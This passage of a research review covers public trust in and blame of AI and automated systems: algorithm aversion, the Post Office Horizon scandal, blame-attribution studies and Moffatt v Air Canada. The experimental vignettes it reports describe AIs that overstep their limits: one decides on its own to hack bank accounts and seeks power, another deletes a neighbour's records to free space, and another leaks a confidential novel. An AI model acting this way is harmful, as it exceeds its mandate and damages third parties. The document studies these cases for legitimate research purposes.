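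But people who say they know more about AI do not always trust it more. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) reports an experiment in which Americans trusted health professionals less when AI had assisted with the diagnosis. Trust fell most among people who reported the most knowledge of AI, and least among those who used AI most often. According to HealthExec's *Why do AI-savvy consumers harbor skepticism toward medical AI?*, the researchers suggest that people who know more may be warier of AI in high-stakes settings because general-purpose AI is not designed for diagnosis. They also suggest that some of these people may be confident but mistaken about what medical AI can do.

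High stakes cannot be the whole reason, since the hospital and cancer patients were also thinking about serious medical decisions. The questions may matter more, because those patients were asked about AI itself, while Chen and Cui's participants were asked about a professional who had used it. A person could be optimistic about medical AI and still think less of a doctor who seems to need its help.

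The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) concludes that more educated people, younger people and men are more positive about AI in every field it covers, but that the evidence on AI literacy is mixed. Education leads to higher incomes and jobs that involve AI, so it could make people more positive without teaching them how AI works. But in Tully and colleagues' study of past use, people who scored higher on a test of history, biology, geography and literature had used AI tools less.

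### Knowing how it works and checking the answer

Willingness and trust don't show whether people act on what an AI tells them. *Mechanism Awareness and Unverified Reliance on Generative AI for Health Information* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) reports a survey in Poland in which 2,590 respondents had used chatbots for health questions. The researchers used three statements to measure how well these respondents understood how chatbots produce answers, then asked whether they had followed a chatbot's health advice without checking it elsewhere.

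People who understood chatbots better were just as likely as others to have followed a chatbot's advice without checking it. But among people who used chatbots equally often and were similar in other ways, better understanding went with about 39% lower odds of doing so. The two results probably differ because people who understand chatbots better also use them more, and heavy users check less. Across the whole group, heavier use would then offset the lower odds that go with better understanding.

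Chatbots' answers seemed to matter more than what people knew about chatbots. The replies are detailed, fluent and personal, and often confirm what the user already believes. People who took these features as signs of a good answer had almost four times the odds of ending their search once they had a convincing reply. The study recruited participants through an open link, many were keen users of health chatbots, and they may not have remembered accurately what they checked. Still, someone who knows that a chatbot predicts words can accept its first reassuring answer about a worrying symptom.

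## When people accept or reject a machine's decision

Many Americans use AI for information without trusting it much. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults in March 2026. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, yet 51% had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about. In April 2025, 37% had used AI for this, while trust was about the same.

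A person can sensibly give both answers, though Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called them contradictory. Another 49% said they could trust AI some of the time, which may be enough for casual research. Someone who asks a chatbot for books on the Ottoman Empire and then looks them up in a library catalogue doesn't have to trust the chatbot's answer.

Acting on an answer without checking it is a clearer case of reliance. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll by Morning Consult. Only 16% of respondents trusted AI "a lot" to provide accurate information, but about a quarter had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it elsewhere. Among the 18% who used AI several times a day, 58% had done so. The one-quarter figure includes the third of Americans who have never used a chatbot,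 so it understates how common this is among users.

The network announced these results on the day of a gala sponsored partly by AI companies. It put the figure for unchecked answers next to one for medical questions, but did not say what the unchecked answers were about. People may have used them for decisions as serious as changing their medication or as minor as how long to boil an egg.

People also say they would not rely on a machine alone, even if they knew it was better than a human. The Quinnipiac interviewers asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, another computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of low trust. Wanting both could also be sensible, because a human can catch some of the AI's mistakes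 even if the human makes more mistakes overall. The 14% are a better example of algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human's decision to a machine's even when the machine does at least as well.

### After the machine makes a mistake

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In three of its five experiments, the task was to predict how well business school students had done, using details from their applications. A statistical model did the same task. Some participants first saw the model's predictions and how far off they were, some made their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model or a human, often themselves, would make the predictions that determined their bonus.

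People who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake. Participants also thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If they pictured the model as a fixed procedure, they would have seen a bad prediction as a permanent defect, but thought a person might do better next time. In this case, seeing the machine as less like an agent could have made people less willing to use it.

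The experiments do not show that people dislike algorithms in general, since participants who had not seen the model make any predictions often chose it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people could even prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. In their experiments, participants typically made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers calculated how far each participant had moved towards the advice:

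weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 70 kg, is then advised that he weighs 80 kg, and changes her guess to 74 kg. She has moved 4 of the 10 kg towards the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it completely. In an experiment of this kind, the average weight on advice was 0.45 when participants thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people, although the advice was identical.

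This preference weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professionals who made national security forecasts, who gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

The two sets of experiments are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants usually had no chance to see the algorithm make mistakes, and they could take some of its advice while keeping the final decision. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people whether to hand over the whole task to a model, sometimes just after they had seen it make mistakes.

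People may value control over a decision for its own sake. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) describes automated decision-making as an exchange in which people give up control to get the best outcome. Reluctance to give up control may help explain why 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents would not want a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and schedules. Many people might still object to taking orders from software even if it drew up rotas well.

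### Which tasks people will hand over

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on how objective the task seems. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) describe four online experiments with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. People trusted and relied on algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as giving dating advice, than for tasks that seemed objective, such as financial advice. They became more willing to use an algorithm when the researchers described the same task in a way that made it seem more objective.

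People seem to prefer AI to a human only if the AI seems more capable and the task does not need personalization; otherwise they prefer a human, as MIT's *How we really judge AI* explains. This finding comes from *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in which Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues combined the results of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. The studies compared people's preferences for AI and for humans in particular situations. Coders rated how capable AI would seem in each situation and how far the task seemed to need a personal approach.

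People might turn to AI for stock forecasts but not for a skin cancer diagnosis, two examples from MIT Sloan (2025). One possible reason is that a patient may accept that the AI is more accurate on average and still think her own skin is a special case. She can think this whether or not she believes the AI has a mind.

The Morning Consult poll offers a small test of the idea. When asked which professions they would want AI to replace, 53% of respondents chose none of those listed. Customer service representatives were the most popular choice at 17%, while hairdressers were among the least popular at 5%. The low figure for hairdressers fits the importance of a personal approach, but plumbers and electricians also got 5%, and few of their customers need to be understood as individuals. People probably doubt that AI can do the repairs, so the other condition, capability, would explain that result.

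The meta-analysis summarizes the evidence better than either "people distrust algorithms" or "people prefer them", but it does not prove that the two conditions cause the preferences. The coders' ratings may differ from what the original participants thought, and tasks that need a personal approach also differ from other tasks in many ways, such as how much is at stake. AI also changed greatly over the period the studies cover. Reluctance to accept AI now seems small on average and appears to be decreasing, perhaps because people see AI as capable of more tasks than before.

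### Would a machine with more of a mind be more acceptable?

People who reject machines because they think a task needs human qualities might be more willing to accept a machine that seems to have those qualities. Bigman and Gray (2018) explored this in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, which describes nine studies. In the first six, participants objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines cannot fully think or feel. In the fifth and sixth, they objected even when the machine's decision turned out well.

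Americans still seem uneasy about machines making such decisions. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it, but opinion was almost evenly split on its use for military surveillance.

Bigman and Gray's evidence that people object partly because machines seem to have too little mind is a statistical link between people's ratings of a machine's mind and their objections. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes how much mind the machine seems to have. Bigman and Gray therefore used their last three studies to try to make machines more acceptable. They limited the machine to giving advice, made it seem more able to feel, or made it seem more expert. Some of these changes showed promise, but people's objections were hard to remove.

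Castelo and colleagues found a similar result for decisions that don't involve morality. When they made algorithms seem more emotionally human, people became more willing to use them for subjective tasks.

But a machine that seems to have feelings can also be less persuasive. In the 2025 study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 410 participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness and completed a decision task in which they could change their answers after receiving advice from a language model. Those who thought the model was more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who thought it had more capacity for experience tended to take less. Pauketat and colleagues cite another example, from a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. People trusted robots that expressed moral values more than robots that expressed emotions.

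These results make sense if people judge a machine by what the particular decision requires. A judge who feels nothing may seem unfit to sentence anyone, because mercy seems to require feeling. Feelings wouldn't help an assistant answer quiz questions, and people may associate emotion with unreliable judgment. That association could also explain why people who watched Chen and colleagues' companion video trusted language models less. A general measure of how much mind people see in a machine would not capture this difference between tasks. Even perceived agency has mixed effects. People may see a system that can plan as more competent, but the experiments with the fictional assistant Corion showed that they may also find it slightly more threatening.

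### "Computer program", "algorithm" or "AI"

Researchers and journalists use many names for automated systems, and the name can influence people's judgments. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) varied the term used for automated decision-making systems in two studies, with 397 and 622 participants. The term affected how people perceived and evaluated the systems, including how complex the systems seemed and how much people trusted them.

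Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people trusted automated decision-making more when they considered its use in a specific field, such as justice or public health, than when they thought about "AI" in general. Someone who is wary of "AI in government" might therefore be less worried about software that schedules vaccinations.

Studies are harder to compare when they use different terms. Dietvorst and colleagues asked about a statistical model, Logg and colleagues about an algorithm, and Quinnipiac about AI. Quinnipiac's interviewers also introduced AI as technology that does human tasks such as "making decisions". Like the definition Pew used until 2026, this description may have made respondents picture something closer to an agent.

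### How to tell good reliance from bad

An acceptance rate does not show whether people were right to accept. Someone who follows a machine's advice 80% of the time may be following it too often or not often enough, depending on which advice was correct. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that accounts for whether the advice was correct. People answer a question alone, see the machine's answer, and then give a final answer. The researchers look at cases where the machine was right and the person's first answer was wrong, and at cases where the reverse was true.

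Here is an invented example with 50 disagreements.

| Person's first answer | Machine's answer | Cases | What the person did | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switched in 30 | 75% |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Held firm in 3 | 30% |

The first rate is fairly good, because she accepted three-quarters of the corrections that would have helped her. The second shows over-reliance, since she gave up 7 of the 10 answers she had got right.

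Telling her to rely on the machine less could be bad advice. She answered 33 of the 50 questions correctly, but she would have got 40 right if she had always followed the machine, and only 10 if she had never followed it. Her problem is that she can't tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones. She switched to its answer almost as often when it was wrong (70% of the time) as when it was right (75%). She would do better by becoming more suspicious of the wrong answers in particular, perhaps by learning which kinds of question the machine handles badly.

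The method requires a known correct answer, so it works for trivia questions or a scan that a biopsy later confirms, but not for deciding who deserves a loan. It also requires people to give their own answer before they see the machine's advice. Outside experiments, people often see the machine's answer first and may never form their own.

### The computer that could not be wrong

People can rely on a machine far too much without seeing it as an agent. The best-known British example is Horizon, an accounting system Fujitsu made for the Post Office. The Post Office held subpostmasters, who ran local branches, responsible when Horizon showed that money was missing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) writes that courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Horizon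 turned out to be faulty, and an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

A change in English law made it easier to rely on computer evidence. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using a computer's output in court to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing this section, a change that the Post Office had wanted, according to the Law Gazette. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly, or that "the computer is always right" in the words of the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), unless there is evidence otherwise.

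In principle, a defendant can overcome the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned. The prosecution must then prove that it worked. But someone running a village post office could not inspect Horizon's code, and the Post Office failed to disclose evidence of the system's problems.

People could believe Horizon's figures without thinking that it knew or wanted anything. In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, Thimbleby suggests that computers are so impressive that people intuitively assume they are reliable. Horizon also had no motive to lie. Once people assumed its figures were right, the obvious explanation for a shortfall was that the subpostmaster had taken the money.

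An earlier Post Office system, Capture, is an even clearer example. It was a bookkeeping program that branches installed from floppy disks, and very little about it resembled an agent. Yet in March 2026 Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the people convicted because of it, told the House of Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first of their cases to reach the Court of Appeal. In his view, the Post Office was still arguing that the computer could not be wrong.

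It is less clear how much the legal presumption mattered. According to the explanatory statement for a Lords amendment, quoted in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, the presumption contributed to miscarriages of justice, including the Horizon scandal. But people might have believed the computer even without it. Nobody measured what the jurors thought Horizon was. The Post Office also had its own reasons to defend the system, so innocent faith in computers cannot explain all the convictions.

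### Attempts to change the presumption

The presumption was still in place in mid-2026. The government had asked for evidence by April 2025 on whether to change it. It proposed to distinguish evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, from evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption by law but withdrew it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt but complained in the same debate that this left an "absurdity" in place.

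The main objection to abolition is that courts could face long delays if prosecutors had to prove each time that the computer had worked, since almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence. Baroness Kidron answered, in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, that leaving such evidence above the law becomes less acceptable as it becomes more common. Lord Arbuthnot also pointed to France, Germany and India, whose courts still function under stricter requirements.

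The judges and lawyers who write the procedural rules share the practical worry. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. The committee approved a narrower change, on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which the committee made in June, did not change the part on hearsay.

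### Following a robot through the smoke

People may also follow a machine that looks much more like an agent, even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each of 26 participants to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. A few minutes later, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, although participants could have left through the door they had entered.

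All 26 participants followed the robot. In smaller follow-up studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

This seems to contradict Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants abandoned a model after seeing it make mistakes. But those participants had time to think and a clear alternative, often their own judgment. People in the smoky corridor had to decide quickly, and a robot that seemed to know the building may have been better than no guide. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. Participants may also have assumed that a university would not let its robot lead them into a real fire.

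The robot moved and pointed, which can make a machine seem like an agent, but the experiment does not show that people followed it for that reason. They might have followed an illuminated arrow just as readily. A hidden researcher was also controlling the robot, so it was not choosing the route itself.

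## Who people hold responsible when an automated system does harm

The Post Office blamed its subpostmasters for the money that Horizon showed as missing, but it could have blamed the software or Fujitsu. When an automated system harms someone, people often have to divide responsibility among the system, its user, the company behind it and sometimes the victim. Researchers who study these judgments often start from the "path model" of blame, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe set out in *A Theory of Blame* (2014).

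### The path to blame

According to the model, people first notice that an event has violated a norm, and then consider whether an agent (here a person or group) caused it. If no agent did, they may be angry or sad but have nobody to blame. If an agent did, they consider whether the agent acted intentionally. They judge an intentional act by the agent's reasons, which can justify it, as self-defence does, or make it worse, as revenge does. If the act was unintentional, they consider whether the agent should have prevented the harm and could have done so. Malle and colleagues call these two conditions obligation and capacity, and argue that people assign blame for an accident only if both are present.

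Suppose a hospital's scheduling software cancels an urgent operation by mistake. The clerk who uses it had a duty to check the day's list, but she could not have prevented the cancellation if the software never displayed it. The supplier had a duty to test the software and could have found the fault. The model therefore predicts that people will blame the supplier more than the clerk.

The model's prediction about the software, which did cause the cancellation, is less clear. Malle and colleagues say that an agent is eligible for blame only if it can understand and remember norms and control its behaviour accordingly, which is why people do not blame infants. Someone who blames the software may think it has these abilities, or may only mean that the fault was in the software.

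People also expect anyone who blames someone to give reasons. Someone can call an act "just wrong" without explaining why, but "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why" would sound unacceptable. Malle and colleagues think this expectation helps keep people's private judgments of blame based on facts. But a person who already wants to blame someone could look for facts that support doing so. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues' theory, Spellman argues that judgments of blame and of cause may influence each other, and that both depend on what people imagine could have happened instead.

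### Who chose to hack the bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people divide blame between an AI and its user. In its experiments, people judged vignettes, which are short written cases that differ in a controlled detail. In the first experiment, 50 people from the UK and the US read that a man had asked a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decided by itself that the best way was to hack into bank accounts, and the hacking cost the bank and its customers millions of dollars.

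On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. They also rated the AI higher for causing the losses (80 vs. 42) and for being able to foresee them (68 vs. 38). When they explained their answers, they mentioned intention and foresight most often, followed by autonomy.

The researchers then changed who decided what in four further experiments, each with about 160 people.

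| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for Brown | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to hack the bank | 47 | 87 | – |
| Brown asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 | – |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 | – |
| The AI told Brown to hack the bank | 57 | 87 | – |
| The AI asked for money, and Brown chose to hack | 26 | 94 | – |
| Brown told the AI to hack, and the developer had ignored a warning | 49 | 88 | 78 |
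| Brown asked for money, the AI chose to hack, and the developer had skipped safety tests | 68 | 36 | 82 |

Participants blamed Brown more when he ordered the hacking, even though the AI carried it out, and blamed the AI more when it chose the hacking itself. Whether the AI also chose the goal made no difference. In the version where it did, Brown only told the AI about his political ambitions, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence. Participants seem to have cared mainly about who chose the harmful act. They do not seem to have blamed the AI in proportion to its autonomy, since an AI that seeks power on its own initiative is much more autonomous than one that misjudges a request.

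In the fourth and fifth rows, the researchers swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown carried it out. People blamed a human more than an AI for the same contribution. Brown received 94 for choosing to hack the bank after a vague request, compared with 74 for the AI when it made the same choice. For making the vague request, Brown received 50 and the AI received 26. When the instruction specified the hacking, Brown received 87 whether he gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer than an AI to refuse an order, so a human who obeys seems to share the intention behind it.

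In the last two rows, the story also described what the developer had done. Participants blamed the developer heavily, although it had not taken part in the hacking. When the AI had chosen to hack, adding the developer lowered the blame on Brown from 50 to 36 but did not significantly change the blame on the AI. The blame on Brown fell even though the new version gave people an extra reason to blame Brown, who had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The developer had clearly done something wrong in both versions, so the results do not show that people would blame a careful developer as much.

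Brown's blame fell further, to 28, when the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. Participants gave the language model 70 and the tool 79. They rated each party separately, so they could blame the components more without blaming Brown less. The result suggests that a company could reduce the blame on users by describing its product in more detail.

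Some of these comparisons are between participants in different experiments, and those in the last three were on average seven to nine years older than those in the second. All the experiments used the same crime. Participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", so they did not have to judge for themselves whether it was acting like an agent. After a real incident, a company and its customers might disagree about whether it was.

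### Mock jurors and the missing defendant

Courts cannot assign fault to an AI, because it is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated what happens to the blame people would otherwise have given it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. In one, a restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website, and it deletes the records of his neighbour's electronics shop to make space on a shared server. In another, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI for feedback, and the AI later reproduces long excerpts for strangers, which costs the author a $100,000 book deal.

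The researchers first taught participants what counts as legal fault. A party is at fault if it acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Participants then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself.

About 36% of respondents gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. They blamed it more often when it had done something harmful. They gave it some fault in 40% of answers about the leaked novel and 37% of those about the deleted records, but in only 16% and 10% of answers about the other two cases. In one of those, nobody could show that the AI's output had been used in the fraud, and in the other, a doctor testified that the AI's diet plan was safe.

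The researchers then told participants that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. They call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. This happened in either 73% or 27% of cases, depending on how one expects people to redistribute the AI's share. Three participants who gave the same first answer in the case of the leaked novel show the difference.

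| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant's new answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant's new answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant's new answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved all of the AI's 15% to the company, as one might expect. The second and third participants instead gave the victim and the user more blame than before. Blame leaked in this way in 71 of the 97 answers (73%) that had originally blamed the AI.

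Alternatively, one might expect everyone's share to grow in proportion:

expected share = first share × 100 / (100 − AI's share)

For the company, this is 40 × 100 / 85, or about 47%. The same calculation gives about 12% for the victim and 41% for the user, which is exactly what the second participant answered. By this standard, only the third participant let blame leak, and the proportion falls to 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (The formula does not work for the two answers that had given the AI all of the fault.)

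Under the first standard, a company should answer for everything its AI does. Nguyen and colleagues give two legal arguments for this. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not negligent. Under the second standard, the AI is more like a defendant who cannot pay. American courts usually divide such a defendant's share among the others in proportion to their fault. The second participant reasoned similarly, writing that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility."

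The 27% is therefore the better estimate of how often people shifted blame towards the victim or the user. The 73% still matters because it shows how often people did not hold the company responsible for all the fault they had seen in its product. This can cost a victim money. If a court deducts the victim's share of fault from $100,000, the third participant's new answer would reduce the author's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

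The study had no comparison group that answered the same question twice without the AI, so some participants may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to it. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and they decided alone, whereas real jurors discuss a case together. The form also listed the AI among the parties, which may have prompted some people to blame it.

The experiment also tested the path model, though only for the people and companies. Participants answered questions about whether each party had caused the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. Each question came with a one-line description of the relevant facts. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one with more obligation and capacity received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% by chance. But parties with identical answers received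 shares of fault within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance. The model seems to predict which party will get more blame much better than it predicts how much each will get.

In a final round, participants learned how a court would turn their percentages into money. Some learned rules with a sharp threshold, such as one under which a victim who is at least 50% at fault gets nothing. Very few people then changed their percentages enough to cross a threshold, but those who did often gave a new justification that did not mention the money. One raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for everything the victim could claim, and justified the change by assuming that the company had given the user reason to think the data would be safe, which the case did not say. That fits Spellman's suggestion that blame can influence how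 people see the facts, though a handful of cases is weak evidence.

### Does seeing a mind lead people to blame the machine?

The path model implies that people should blame a machine more if they think it can plan and control itself. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies of this idea. In the first, 180 people read about AI systems that had done something wrong, such as labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas. They rated the AI's mental capacities and divided 100% of the responsibility between the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned only 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmer and 35% to the company. Those who saw more agency or more experience in the AI gave it more responsibility (correlations of 0.36 and 0.39) and gave the company slightly less.

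The other two studies were designed to change how much mind people saw in an AI, to test whether seeing a mind causes blame. In the second, 163 people read about AI systems involved in unfair decisions, such as one that put high-status staff first in the queue for Covid vaccines. Some read only a plain description. Others read that the vaccine AI was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old who had a dog and liked *Star Wars*. Such details raised blame on the AI from 2.4 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. They did not reduce blame on any of the humans or organisations involved, which was slightly higher, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

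In the third study, giving the AI a name, a hobby and the ability to "make intentional decisions" raised its share from 6% to 10% and lowered the company's from 29% to 23%. This is weaker evidence of scapegoating than it may seem, because the shares again had to add up to 100%, so any increase for the AI had to come from somebody else. Joo also used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Neither result would have been statistically significant on the more usual two-sided test.

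Joo writes in the abstract that people blame AI more when they see a mind in it, and adds in the conclusion that this reduces the accountability of the humans involved. The first claim has more support than the second, because only the company received less blame, and only when participants had to divide a fixed total of blame.

Nguyen and colleagues found little sign of even the first effect. The share of fault that mock jurors gave the AI correlated at 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience, both small enough to be due to chance. But Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems that participants used in daily life, while Joo asked about the AI in the story. A person may think that ChatGPT has no mind and still think that an AI that deletes a shop's records made a decision. Two-thirds of the mock jurors also gave AI the lowest possible ratings for experience, so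 the ratings varied too little to reveal much of a correlation. The training in legal fault may also have encouraged jurors to rely on the facts of the case instead of their general impressions of AI.

Earlier experiments suggest that people hold a robot more responsible when it is human-like or behaves autonomously. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, describe one in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. In another, people gave a robot more of the blame or credit for a result when it behaved autonomously, even when that behaviour had not directly contributed to the result.

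People probably blame a system more when they see a mind in it, but who chose the harmful action seems to matter more. In Joo's study, describing Tay as having hobbies raised the blame it received by about a tenth of the scale. In Carro and Lagnado's second experiment, blame on the AI was higher by about a quarter of the scale when it chose to hack than when it was ordered to. The studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison. Joo collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and people may now think differently about what an AI can decide.

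### The nearest human

Even when a machine made the decision, the person using or supervising it may get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with the media coverage of them, and calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the nearest human operator takes the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology instead. This can happen by accident or on purpose.

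The path model suggests why this might happen. A clerk who supervises hospital software plainly has an obligation to catch its mistakes. Her capacity to do so depends on details such as what the screen displayed and how many cases she had to check in an hour. People outside the hospital rarely know these details, so they may assume she could have done what she was supposed to do.

The subpostmasters, who could not inspect Horizon's code, were in a similar position. Some of the mock jurors' answers also fit the idea, since they assigned part of the AI's fault to the person who had used it. Carro and Lagnado's results fit it less well, because participants blamed Brown much less than the AI or its developer, even though he had left the AI unsupervised. However, Brown was an ordinary customer who made a request, not an operator in charge of a system, and participants knew from the story exactly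 what the developer had done wrong. Early news reports of an accident often can't provide that information.

Elish's concept describes how blame can be misplaced, but it does not imply that blaming an operator is always unfair. An operator who ignored a clear alarm was obliged and able to prevent the harm. Research on car crashes, where a human may share control with the car, has tested more directly how people divide blame between the two.

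### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested passengers could apply for its reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later said the airline did not allow this. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability regarding misinformation*, Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares. According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to a page about bereavement travel. Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia and won in February 2024.

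Air Canada's main defence in *Moffatt v Air Canada* was that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, according to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024). The tribunal concluded that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". The case is famous for the claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but that claim was the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's vaguer argument. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*).

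An employee represented the airline, and apparently nobody presented evidence about what the chatbot was or who had programmed it. The airline was therefore probably not making a carefully planned attempt to have an AI recognised as a legal person. Comparing the chatbot with an employee would not obviously have helped the airline either, since employers are generally liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work. In law, an agent acts on somebody else's behalf, so calling a chatbot an "agent" in that sense suggests that the company is responsible for what it does.

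Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rules elsewhere on its website. This defence would have shifted responsibility to the victim, as some of the mock jurors did. The tribunal found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot. Air Canada had published the wrong answer, whether customers saw the chatbot as an agent that knew the airline's policies or as a database of them.

### Is it a mistake to blame a machine?

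Blame is supposed to change how people behave. Malle and colleagues argue that it works because people want to keep good relationships and status in their community, which they risk losing if they violate its norms. There is little evidence that an AI has anything comparable to lose. An AI also cannot compensate a victim, so if people blame only the AI, the victim has nobody to claim compensation from.

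Blaming a machine can also help the people in charge of it avoid criticism. Joo describes how Stanford Medical Center distributed its first Covid vaccines in 2020. The list for doses included only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians, but it also included some administrators and people working remotely. The hospital's leaders apologised but attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms", and protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks", even though somebody at the hospital had decided to use the algorithm.

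Blaming an AI is also easy because it doesn't risk punishing an innocent person. Joo cites a study by Dong and Bocian, which found that people attributed responsibility to AI for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. Misunderstanding of AI alone does not obviously explain this difference.

People who blame an AI may understand that a company is behind it. One mock juror gave an AI 35% of the fault for deleting a shop's records, but added that it could do so only because the company's settings allowed it. Another, after learning that the AI could not legally be at fault, gave the AI's share to the company because "its creator should bear the burden". People like these may assign fault to the AI to show which part of the company's product failed.

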